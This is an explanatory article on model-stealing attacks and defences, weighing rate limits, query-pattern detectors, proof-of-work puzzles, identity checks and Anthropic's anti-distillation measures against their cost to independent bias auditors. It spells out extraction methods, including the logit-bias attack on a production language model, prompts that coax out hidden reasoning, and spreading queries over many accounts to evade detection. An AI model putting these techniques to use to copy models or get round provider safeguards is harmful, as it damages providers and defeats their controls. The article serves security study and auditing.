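# Defences against model stealing, and what they cost independent testing for bias and flaws

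## Copying a model and testing it through the same interface

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by using the answers it returns to users. Without breaking into any system, the copier sends inputs, records the outputs, and uses these pairs to build a surrogate, a model that behaves like the original. Companies that sell access to models have added defences against extraction. These defences also affect outsiders who test models for bias or other faults, because they send much the same queries through the same interface.

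A provider is the company or public body that runs a model and lets others query it. A query is one input and the answer returned. Most queries go through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and read the replies. For example, a loan broker's software sends an applicant's details and receives a probability of repayment, or a developer sends a question to a large language model and receives text. Neither the broker nor the developer can see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. The literature calls this black-box access. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared the cloud services of the time and found that BigML let users download a whole model, while Amazon and Google only allowed queries.

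The copier wants the model, or something that works like it, and the obvious motive is to use it for free. Model owners on Google's platform charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries at the time, and a copier who pays for a few hundred may never have to pay again. Tramèr and colleagues list other motives. A spammer with a copy of the spam filter can test messages in private until one gets through, and some copies reveal details of the people in the training data. Providers often pay for training up front and earn the money back through query fees, which a cheap copy undercuts. *Model Extraction*, a short threat description from the American research organisation RAND, adds that providers can also lose their competitive advantage and have trouble attracting investors.

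An audit is a systematic test of a model for bias, fragility or other defects. It might check whether a lending model refuses women whom it would approve as men, whether a face-analysis system fails more often on dark skin, or whether a chatbot's medical advice changes with the patient's name. An audit is independent when the auditor does not answer to the provider. Independent audits matter because the people whom a model scores cannot inspect it, and a provider that tests its own product also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. An auditor has no use for the weights themselves, but an outsider with black-box access can learn how a model treats people only by querying it about many people and recording the answers.

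### Three queries to a lending model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a logistic regression, one of the simplest and most popular models for yes-or-no outcomes. The model has two features. Income is x1, on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one step above it. Group membership is x2, which equals 1 if the applicant belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise. The output is a probability of repayment:

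p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1x1 + w2x2 + b))

The lender keeps w1, w2 and b secret. An outsider knows the form of the equation and can send in any applicant, real or invented. Turning the equation round gives the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b

Anyone can compute the left side from the API's answer. The right side is a plain sum of the secrets, so each query gives one linear equation, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for three unknowns.

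| Applicant sent (x1, x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds, rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w1 + b = 2.5, so w1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w2 + b = −0.5, so w2 = −1 |

The copier can now score any applicant without asking the lender. For example, an applicant with above-average income who belongs to the group has the input (1, 1), and the copy gives log-odds of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.818.

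The same three lines also serve as an audit. The weight on group membership is −1, so belonging to the group multiplies an applicant's odds by e^−1, or about 0.37. Of two applicants with the same average income, the one outside the group scores 62.2% and the one in it scores 37.8%. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, it rejects the group member, who would need half a step more income to match the other's score. A regulator could act on this finding, but the lender can't tell from its logs whether the queries came from an auditor or from someone stealing the model.

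An auditor who cares only about the group penalty needs two queries here rather than three, because the answers at (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ by w2 and the query at (1, 0) can be skipped. With fifty features, the copier needs fifty-one queries and the auditor still needs two. This shortcut works only if group membership is one of the model's inputs and the auditor knows that the model is a logistic regression. A lender can drop x2 but keep the applicant's postcode, which may stand in for it. No single weight then measures the disparity, so the auditor has to send many realistic applicants from both groups and compare how often each group gets a favourable result. The difference between those two rates is the parity gap, and estimating it can take far more than three queries.

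### From three queries to d + 1

The same method works for any number of features. A logistic regression with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that no query is a linear combination of the others. Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several public data sets with two classes, then extracted each model from d + 1 answers. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities agreed to within a billionth.

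On Google's platform such an attack would have cost less than ten cents. According to the paper, a customer who plans to make more than d + 1 queries does better to copy the model first and then use the copy, which is awkward for anyone selling access. This holds however much data the owner used to train the model. The copier can also choose all the queries in advance, so the whole attack fits into one batch request.

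Models with more than two outcomes take somewhat more work. Each answer contains a probability for every class, which supplies several equations at once. These equations have no neat algebraic solution, but ordinary optimisation software can handle them. For a five-class regression with 530 unknowns, 530 queries were enough to copy the model completely, and 265 gave a copy that matched the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.7% agreement with one query per unknown and 99.96% with five. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a later survey, puts equation-solving at one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model.

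*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) also notes that the copier has to know the model's architecture, and that the inputs need not be realistic or even meaningful. The second point makes copying somewhat different from auditing, since random numbers are enough for solving equations but reveal little about how a lender treats actual applicants.

Solving equations does not work for decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, so Tramèr and colleagues copied them with systematic queries. Every path through a tree ends in a leaf, and the confidence value returned with an answer often identifies that leaf. The copier submits an applicant, notes the value, then varies one feature while holding the rest fixed to find the point at which the value changes. That point is one of the tree's dividing lines. Repeating this for every feature and every leaf reveals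 the whole tree.

One of the trees they copied in this way predicted credit risk from a well-known German data set. It took 1,150 queries to BigML and a little over ten minutes. The procedure of changing one thing about an applicant and holding the rest fixed is also what an auditor would do to find out whether sex or nationality affects the decision. (The researchers had trained the Amazon and BigML models themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for other people's property. That the services leaked is beyond dispute; whether thieves were already using the leak is another matter, which the experiment could not settle.)

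All of this depends on the probabilities. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the equations in the worked example could not be written. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy comparable multiclass and neural models from labels alone, matching the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Training a surrogate

A modern image classifier has millions of parameters, and outsiders may not know how its layers fit together, so the copier trains a new model instead of solving for the weights. The copier collects suitable inputs, such as photographs from the web, sends them to the provider and records the answers. The copier then trains the new model to reproduce those answers, using them as very cheap substitutes for a human annotator's labels, without the provider knowing that it is supplying training data.

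Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tried this on a classifier with 193 million parameters that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. They gave the copier ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories. The best surrogate, trained on the classifier's answers to all of these photographs, agreed with the original about 96% of the time, on a lenient measure that considers the five most likely labels. A model trained on ImageNet's own free labels, with no queries, already reached 95%. Over a million queries may therefore add little where good public labels exist, but the provider's answers are much more valuable to a copier who has no such labels.

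The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on how the copier chooses them. Both copiers and testers have a query budget, the total number of queries they can make before they run out of money or time, or the provider stops them. Choosing informative queries is one way to learn more within that budget. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a secret income threshold and returns only the decision. Submitting ten applicants with random incomes will, on average, narrow the threshold to an interval covering nearly a fifth of the whole income range. If each applicant's income is instead set at the middle of the interval still in doubt, ten applicants narrow it to less than a thousandth of the range.

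The same logic applies to models with many features. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the copier uses earlier answers to design more informative queries, and so needs fewer of them. Many of the best queries lie near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. A tester looking for fragility also searches there, because a model is fragile if a trivial change to the input flips the result.

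The other way to use fewer queries is to train the surrogate partly on inputs that are never sent to the original model. Jagielski and colleagues tested a method that learns from a small set of answers together with many unlabelled pictures. On photographs of house numbers, 250 queries gave a surrogate with 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. Ordinary training on 4,000 answers reached only 94.3%. On a harder set of small colour photographs, the surrogate reached 88.0% with 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000, against 95.8% for the original. These tests generously assumed that the copier had the original's own training pictures, though not their labels. Even so, many customers send more than 250 queries in a morning, so a defence that looks for suspicious volume would not detect this copying.

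So far "copy" has covered two different goals, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the right answer. Fidelity is the probability that a surrogate g gives the same answer as the original f, right or wrong, so that g(x) = f(x) for an input x drawn from some population. The two goals differ where the original makes mistakes. If a lender's model wrongly refuses a class of reliable borrowers, an accurate copy approves them, while a faithful copy also refuses them. A competitor who wants a good product should prefer accuracy. Someone planning to attack the original needs fidelity, and so does an auditor studying a copy in its place, because the auditor is looking for the original's mistakes.

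High fidelity is hard to achieve by training. Jagielski and colleagues took a small classifier of clothing pictures and gave the copier the original's training set and exact settings. Fidelity stopped at about 93.4%, and also fixing the random numbers used in training raised it only to 93.7%. Two runs of the same procedure end in slightly different models, and the copier cannot prevent this. Agreement was easiest to achieve on typical examples. It fell to between 65% and 74% on pictures that an attacker had doctored to cause errors, and was lower still on random noise.

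A surrogate good enough to sell may be too inaccurate to serve as evidence of bias in the original model. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a lender's model on 6.6% of applicants in each of two groups. The approval rate it gives for either group could be off by up to 6.6 percentage points, and if the errors run in opposite directions, the gap between the groups could be off by about 13 points. Many gaps worth finding are smaller than that. This is a worst case, since errors will often cancel, and the 6.6% figure comes from clothing data, so the rate for credit may differ.

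Jagielski and colleagues showed that one narrow class of models can still be copied with algebra. These are networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Along a straight line through the inputs, the slope of the network's output changes exactly where one unit switches on or off. From that change the copier can compute the unit's weights up to their sign, which a further step determines. Once every unit is known, the copier can find the last layer by least squares. The copy matches the original on all inputs, including those the original gets wrong. But the attack needs raw outputs at 64-bit precision. The same paper also proves that copying some networks exactly takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width, so no efficient method can work for every network.

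### One layer of a production language model

These exact methods did not work on language models, which are vastly larger and take words rather than numbers as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure the slope. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still extracted part of one in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack remains the clearest case of a small convenience for users causing a leak. It is now historical, because it targeted models that OpenAI offered in January 2024, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

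A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it produces a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and its last layer turns this list into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Llama, Meta's open model, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the version. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of a few thousand fixed lists, and the numbers in the hidden state are the weights.

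The attack exploited that mismatch. If an outsider collects the complete scores for more than h random prompts, the additional lists add nothing new. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, shows where this happens, which gives h exactly or nearly so. On an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the count of significant singular values stopped rising once the number of prompts passed 2,048. The same calculation also yields the last layer, though multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix that an outsider cannot determine through queries.

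No commercial API returned complete scores, but several returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias", a bonus that makes chosen tokens more likely. Developers use this bonus to limit a model's output. Carlini and colleagues used it to push four obscure tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then read the log-probabilities and corrected for the known bonus, repeating the process across the vocabulary to reconstruct the complete scores.

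Extracting the entire last layer of ada, a small OpenAI model, took fewer than 20 million queries and cost about 4 dollars. For babbage, which is twice as wide, it took fewer than 40 million queries and cost about 12 dollars. The team also worked out the width of two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed the numbers but asked the team not to publish them. The team did not extract the last layer of those models, which they estimated would cost 2,000 dollars for one and 8,000 for the other.

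The researchers asked OpenAI for permission beforehand, worked with the company to check the results, and deleted the data afterwards. They also warned other services that might be exposed. They were testing security, and only the prior agreement distinguished them from other people who copy models.

Carlini and colleagues proposed remedies that included removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing any query that asks for both a logit bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google made changes along these lines. The paper acknowledges that each remedy has a downside for honest users. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had extracted. They left open whether this kind of exact theft is more dangerous than the cruder method of training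 on a model's answers.

### Distilling a language model

Providers of large language models now complain about the cruder method, distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is surrogate training applied to text. Someone writes prompts, collects the teacher's replies, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses "adversarial" only for cases in which an outsider distils a model covertly or against the developer's terms. The technique is the same whether or not the developer permits it.

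The student acquires skill and need not agree with the teacher sentence by sentence, so this is copying for accuracy in the terms above. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so most providers hide it from users. The Forum's brief describes ways around this. A distiller can ask for step-by-step reasoning on hard problems, submit a draft argument for the model to improve, or have the model grade other models' work and explain its criteria. According to the brief, people also do each of these things for benign reasons. A tester who wants to know why a model rated one CV above another will also ask it to explain its criteria.

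Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of running campaigns to copy the company's Claude models. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says the traffic came through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers who offer access in countries where Anthropic does not. The DeepSeek prompts asked Claude, among other things, to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. MiniMax's prompts concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within a day.

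The total divided by the number of accounts is about 700 exchanges each. Use surely varied widely between accounts, but the average is small. Attackers spread a campaign of many millions of exchanges across accounts so that each stays under the rate limit, the cap on what one account may send in a given time. The campaign can then look like many moderately busy customers. An honest auditor working from a single account could easily stand out more.

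These attributions come from Anthropic alone. It says that it linked each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", using internet addresses, the data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Its post describes this evidence but does not publish it. Anthropic also has interests at stake, as the injured party and as an advocate of American export controls on chips, which the same post defends. The figures may still be right, and outsiders can hardly produce better ones because only the provider holds the logs.

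In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, published by CNN on the day of the announcement, Liu (2026) reported that the network had asked all three accused firms for comment. The article included no response from them. Liu added that DeepSeek had not yet commented publicly on a similar accusation OpenAI had made earlier that month.

In June, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported on a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba, a Chinese technology group, of the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic. In July, researchers openly doubted American claims about Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that they saw a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations instead.

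By September the American government was making the same accusation. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) highlights the claim that Z.AI was still collecting material for reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year.

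China's Ministry of Commerce answered within days. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry's reply disputes the label at least as much as the facts. Neither side has published a measurement of how much the student models learned. The volumes measure only how much text somebody allegedly collected, and a laboratory that collects thirteen million replies may learn a great deal from them or may find that its own research would have produced the same results anyway.

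### How many queries copying takes

The query counts below are hard to compare because queries vary widely in length. Carlini and colleagues could send tens of millions for a few dollars, since each needed only a token or so in reply. An exchange in which a model plans and writes a program may take thousands of tokens. The goals also differ, from copying every weight exactly to collecting text worth training on.

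| Model copied | Queries | What the copier got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with d features, probabilities returned | d + 1 (41 on average, 113 at most) | Exact copy | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | Same answer on all tested inputs | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Neural network with 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 99.96% fidelity | Tramèr and colleagues |
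| Classifiers of small images, ten classes | 250 to 4,000 | 89% to 98% fidelity | Jagielski and colleagues |
| Image classifier with 193 million parameters | 130,000 to 1.3 million | 88% to 96% fidelity on the five likeliest labels | Jagielski and colleagues |
| Last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage | Under 20 million and under 40 million | The layer, up to an unknown linear transformation | Carlini and colleagues |
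| Skills of Claude, by distillation (alleged) | Over 150,000 to over 13 million per campaign | Training text; benefit to the student unknown | Anthropic |

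## Limits on queries and monitoring of accounts

The simplest way to make copying a model harder is to limit how many answers one customer can collect. A rate limit caps an account's queries at B(t) in any period of length t, and the provider refuses or delays any queries beyond that.

Many servers enforce the bound with a method called a token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models process, so "credits" is a clearer name for them. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b credits and gains r credits a second until it is full. Every query uses up one credit. When the bucket is empty, the server returns an error message, usually code 429, "too many requests". An account starts any period with at most b credits and gains at most rt more during it, so

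B(t) = b + rt

If the bucket holds 60 queries (b = 60) and refills at one per second (r = 1), a customer with a full bucket can send 60 queries at once and then one every second. This allows at most 120 queries in a minute, 3,660 in an hour and 86,460 in a day. The bucket's size matters for short bursts, but the total over a long campaign depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

Most rate limits exist for reasons unrelated to copying. A burst of queries from one customer can slow the service for others, and a deliberate flood can take it down. Limits also let a provider share out scarce hardware and charge more for a higher cap. These limits control the load on the servers at a given moment, so the allowance keeps renewing. Copying depends on the total data collected, so someone who spreads ten thousand queries over a month, without straining the servers, ends up with the same data as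 someone who sends them in an hour. A limit against copying therefore has to apply even when the servers have spare capacity and the customer offers to pay for more queries.

No workable cap on queries is low enough to stop someone from copying the smallest models. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 41 queries for each logistic regression they copied, which is less than one full bucket in the example above.

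### One account and many accounts

If a copier needs N queries and has k accounts, each limited to r queries a day, copying the model takes about N / (kr) days, ignoring bursts. The table below applies an arbitrary cap of 1,000 queries a day to some of the query counts given earlier.

| Target | Queries | 1 account | 100 accounts | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | 28 hours | 17 minutes | Seconds |
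| Neural network with 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 11 days | 2.7 hours | Under a minute |
| Image classifier with 193 million parameters | 1.3 million | 3.6 years | 13 days | 78 minutes |
| Claude, all three alleged campaigns | 16 million | 44 years | 160 days | 16 hours |

The cap seriously hinders a copier using one account to copy a large model, but it barely hinders a network of 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in February 2026. The calculation assumes that the accounts can work in parallel. Collecting text for distillation is easy to divide among accounts, but copying the decision tree is harder to divide because the copier has to see one answer before choosing the next query.

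The alleged campaigns involved 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 700 per account. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would not have stopped the average account. To stretch the same number of exchanges over a year, a provider would have to limit each account to fewer than two queries a day, which no paying customer would accept.

An outside auditor usually has one account, so the delays in the one-account column apply. An audit that needs 50,000 answers would take 50 days at this cap, and the provider might replace the model before the audit was finished.

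### Total query budgets

A provider can also cap the total number of queries an account may ever make. For a logistic regression with d features, the cap would have to be below d + 1 to leave some of the weights undetermined. A cap that low would also block legitimate customers, such as a loan broker who needs to query the service for more than d + 1 applicants.

Larger models leave more room for a query budget, but the budget still misses well-equipped copiers. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, compared the query counts of several attacks on small image classifiers. Copiers who already had suitable unlabelled pictures needed fewer than 10,000 queries. Those who sent unrelated photographs used up to 50,000, and those who had no pictures and generated artificial ones needed between 2 million and 20 million. A budget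 of 100,000 queries would stop only the copiers without pictures, along with honest customers who need more queries than that. Copiers who can open several accounts could also exceed the budget.

### Detecting unusual sequences of queries

A query count gives little information about what a customer is doing, so some defences examine the queries themselves. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed PRADA, a detector that measures the distance between each new query from an account and the account's nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. For pictures, this is the straight-line distance between their lists of pixel values.

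Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the team expected distances between honest customers' queries to do much the same. Attackers at the time typically started with a few real pictures and altered them in fixed steps to probe the model. Many of the distances between their queries were therefore almost equal, which produces a spike instead of a bell curve.

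PRADA waits until an account has supplied more than 100 distances. It discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality, to the others:

W = (Σ aᵢdᵢ)² / Σ (dᵢ − m)²

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances in order of size, m is their mean, and the a's are constants from the normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances don't follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the provider chooses.

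Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two models, one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises German traffic signs. On the digit model, it raised no false alarms. It caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, the first 100 of which were ordinary pictures, and a slower attack after 5,560. On the traffic sign model, the threshold that produced no false alarms never detected one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but that rate excludes one group of honest users.

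The omitted users were simulated cars that repeatedly photograph the same sign as they approach it. Pictures of one sign lie close together and far from pictures of the next, so the distances between pictures do not follow a bell curve either. At the strict threshold, PRADA raised many false alarms on these users. An auditor who sends pairs of applicants that differ in one detail would produce a similar pattern, although the team did not test this. Juuti and colleagues conceded that providers might not be able to rely on PRADA in every setting.

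Even the low false-positive rates need careful reading, because they count chunks of queries rather than customers. The team split each simulated customer's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50, and counted a chunk as a false positive if it contained at least one alarm. At an intermediate threshold for traffic signs, the rate was 0.6% of chunks. If those alarms fell evenly and independently, about half of all honest customers would set off at least one over 6,000 queries. In practice the alarms probably cluster, so most customers would set off none and a few would find the service nearly unusable.

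PRADA's main weakness is that it looks for a particular style of copying. A copier who sends only real, unaltered photographs leaves no spike, and Dziedzic and colleagues noted that PRADA does not generalise to such attacks. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, compared the distances from honest and copying traffic and judged PRADA unsuitable against several newer methods for the same reason. Artificial pictures can also get past PRADA. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that it flagged none of 300,000 synthetic digits, though the paper is promoting its own attack.

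Juuti and colleagues also tested a copier who knew exactly how the detector worked. This copier could avoid an alarm by adding useless queries that restored the bell curve, but this took three to ten times as many extra queries. That is a real burden for someone with one account and a small budget, but much less of one for an organisation that can already send millions of queries.

Later detectors instead check whether queries resemble the data for which the provider built the model. Dziedzic and colleagues describe one, VarDetect, which assumes that the provider can gradually collect suspicious inputs that differ clearly from normal ones. A copier with realistic data would blend in with normal traffic, unlike a tester who deliberately sends strange inputs to see whether the model breaks.

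### Making users pay in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues wanted a defence that leaves the answers intact and does not have to identify copiers. Their scheme uses proof of work, which means that a user's computer must solve a puzzle before it can read each batch of answers. The puzzles become harder as the user learns more about the model.

The puzzle is HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses for mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer adds one ending after another to it. The computer runs each attempt through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number of apparently random bits, and stops when the result begins with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the user's work, while the server can check the solution with a single computation.

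The harder part is estimating how much an answer reveals. The defence uses PATE, a method from privacy research, in which the provider trains several "teacher" models on its own data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all the teachers agree, the answer reveals little beyond what any competent model would have given. If they are split, the answer depends on finer details of the training data, and the user must do more computation to get it.

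PATE adds random noise of size σ to the votes. When two answers compete, with n1 votes for the leader and n2 for the other, the chance that the noise reverses the result is

½ erfc((n1 − n2) / 2σ)

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. The team used 250 teachers and a σ of 10 for its digits model. At those settings a vote of 240 to 10 has practically no chance of being reversed, and a vote of 130 to 120 has a 24% chance. The second query is therefore much more expensive.

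The server adds up each user's costs and compares the total with an ordinary user's total after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle rises exponentially with the difference. The team set the scale so that an ordinary user would need at most twice as long as before. The following results are for a model that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes with 95.6% accuracy.

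| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Copier with artificial pictures only | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |
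| Copier with unlabelled pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 92% |

(The ordinary user has an accuracy figure because the team trained a copy on those answers too, for comparison.)

The scheme slows ordinary users by much less than its twofold limit allows, adding between 3% and 23% to their time across the three models in the team's main comparison. It also makes copying much harder for those with unsuitable data. But the copier in the last row, who uses the semi-supervised method that Jagielski and colleagues tested, gets the best copy of all for about half a minute of extra work. On the other two models, the same method took 3% and 14% longer. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that suitable unlabelled pictures may be hard to collect. That is true for some tasks, but a commercial rival probably has plenty. Even the 24-hour job needs only one computer.

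Testers might face harder puzzles than the ordinary users in this experiment. The team assumed that a legitimate user sends randomly chosen pictures of the kind the model is meant for. Someone testing for fragility looks for inputs near the decision boundary, where the teachers are more likely to disagree, so their puzzles could soon become as hard as those given to someone copying the model. An auditor who sends realistic applicant profiles at random should get easier ones.

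The difficulty depends on each user's total, so a copier can also keep it low by dividing the queries among many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it, but left testing this to future work. The method also requires the provider to train dozens or hundreds of teachers (the team used 50 for the colour photographs), which is reasonable for a small classifier but hardly practical for a large language model.

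### Identity checks and bans

All these measures apply to accounts or users, so they work only as well as the provider can tell how many people are using its accounts. If identity checks reduced a network of 24,000 accounts to 240, the 16 million exchanges in the earlier example would take 67 days instead of 16 hours at 1,000 queries per account per day. The rate limit, almost useless against the larger network, would then give the provider about two months to notice the attack.

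Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It said people most commonly exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. They are also obvious routes for a university group that studies bias or an independent security researcher. Anthropic's announcement did not describe the new checks, and the company did not publish how many honest applicants they turn away, so outsiders cannot tell how much the checks hinder testers. A tester who passes them still loses some anonymity, and a provider that knows which account belongs to an auditor could treat that account differently.

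Identity checks also miss customers who come through a reseller. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

For this reason, Anthropic also looks for connections between accounts. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, it found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Single prompts were often unremarkable. One example in the post is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support conclusions with complete reasoning, which any office worker might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The signs it lists include high volume, repetitive structure and a narrow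 subject, and a large audit can have all three.

A ban is useful if it comes quickly and a replacement account is expensive. An honest user has more to lose from a ban than a reseller with thousands of spare accounts, because it can end a study halfway through. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. This helps to catch networks that move between services, but it could also spread a mistaken suspicion from one provider to the next.

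### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, describes how several of these defences work together. The company claims that, on early evidence, they have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

Most of the new measures protect Claude's hidden chain of thought. A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to extract it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) lists Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models covered. Anthropic has also restricted the transfer of reasoning records between models, conversations and accounts. Since 31 August, new API accounts have been unable to edit certain earlier parts of a conversation on compatible models. Some legitimate developers had to update their software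 as a result.

Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face tighter usage caps and possible bans. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Closing accounts quickly is much more effective when usage is also capped. For example, if a cap held each account to a steady 1,000 queries a day, an account closed after two hours would have collected about 83 answers, and 16 million exchanges would take some 190,000 accounts. Anthropic's real caps differ from this illustration, and "often" leaves room for campaigns that lasted much longer.

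On 24 September, Anthropic also resumed charging for certain requests that it blocks before Claude has answered. According to the French technology site Clubic, the aim is to make repeated attempts more expensive. If a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, and the classifier blocks a share q of a customer's requests, each answer costs the customer 1 / (1 − q) times the normal price. A distiller who has 99 in 100 requests blocked would pay 100 times the normal price per answer, while a customer who has one in 1,000 blocked would pay about 0.1% more.

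That calculation is reassuring for the average honest customer, but false positives may not be spread evenly. A tester may send one question in 5,000 versions, changing only a name or an age. If the question's wording triggers the classifier, it could block most of the versions, and the tester would pay for an experiment with almost no results. Radar Digital reports that charges for distillation-related blocks apply only in categories where Anthropic's systems record fewer than 0.1% false positives. This limits wrongful charges overall but doesn't guarantee that a particular tester will face few of them.

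Every figure for the success of these measures comes from Anthropic. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens than before. That is a fall of 90 to 99%, and distillers would still be extracting ten times as much after a 90% fall as after a 99% fall. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates of how much identified distillers had extracted.

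Distillers the company fails to identify may not appear in the figures. If some have changed their methods and escaped notice, the measured fall would be larger than the real one. The estimate also covers only reasoning, and a rival can still train on Claude's final answers. A large reduction is still plausible, because blocking a known technique on a company's own servers often works well at first. But the company admits that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new protections together, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

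The defences have also cost Anthropic money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports the company's statement that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. Anthropic presumably believes that many of the paying customers it gave up were distillers, but its belief does not establish how many were.

The false-positive rate matters most to outside testers. Anthropic puts it at less than 0.1%, but the press reports that repeat this figure don't specify what it is a share of. If it is a share of legitimate requests, a tester who sends 20,000 could expect to lose fewer than 20, provided that the errors fall evenly. If it is a share of legitimate accounts, up to one honest customer in a thousand might be flagged, and that customer could lose far more than 20 requests. If it is a share of tokens, long requests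 would count for more than short ones, so the rate would not translate directly into a number of requests or accounts.

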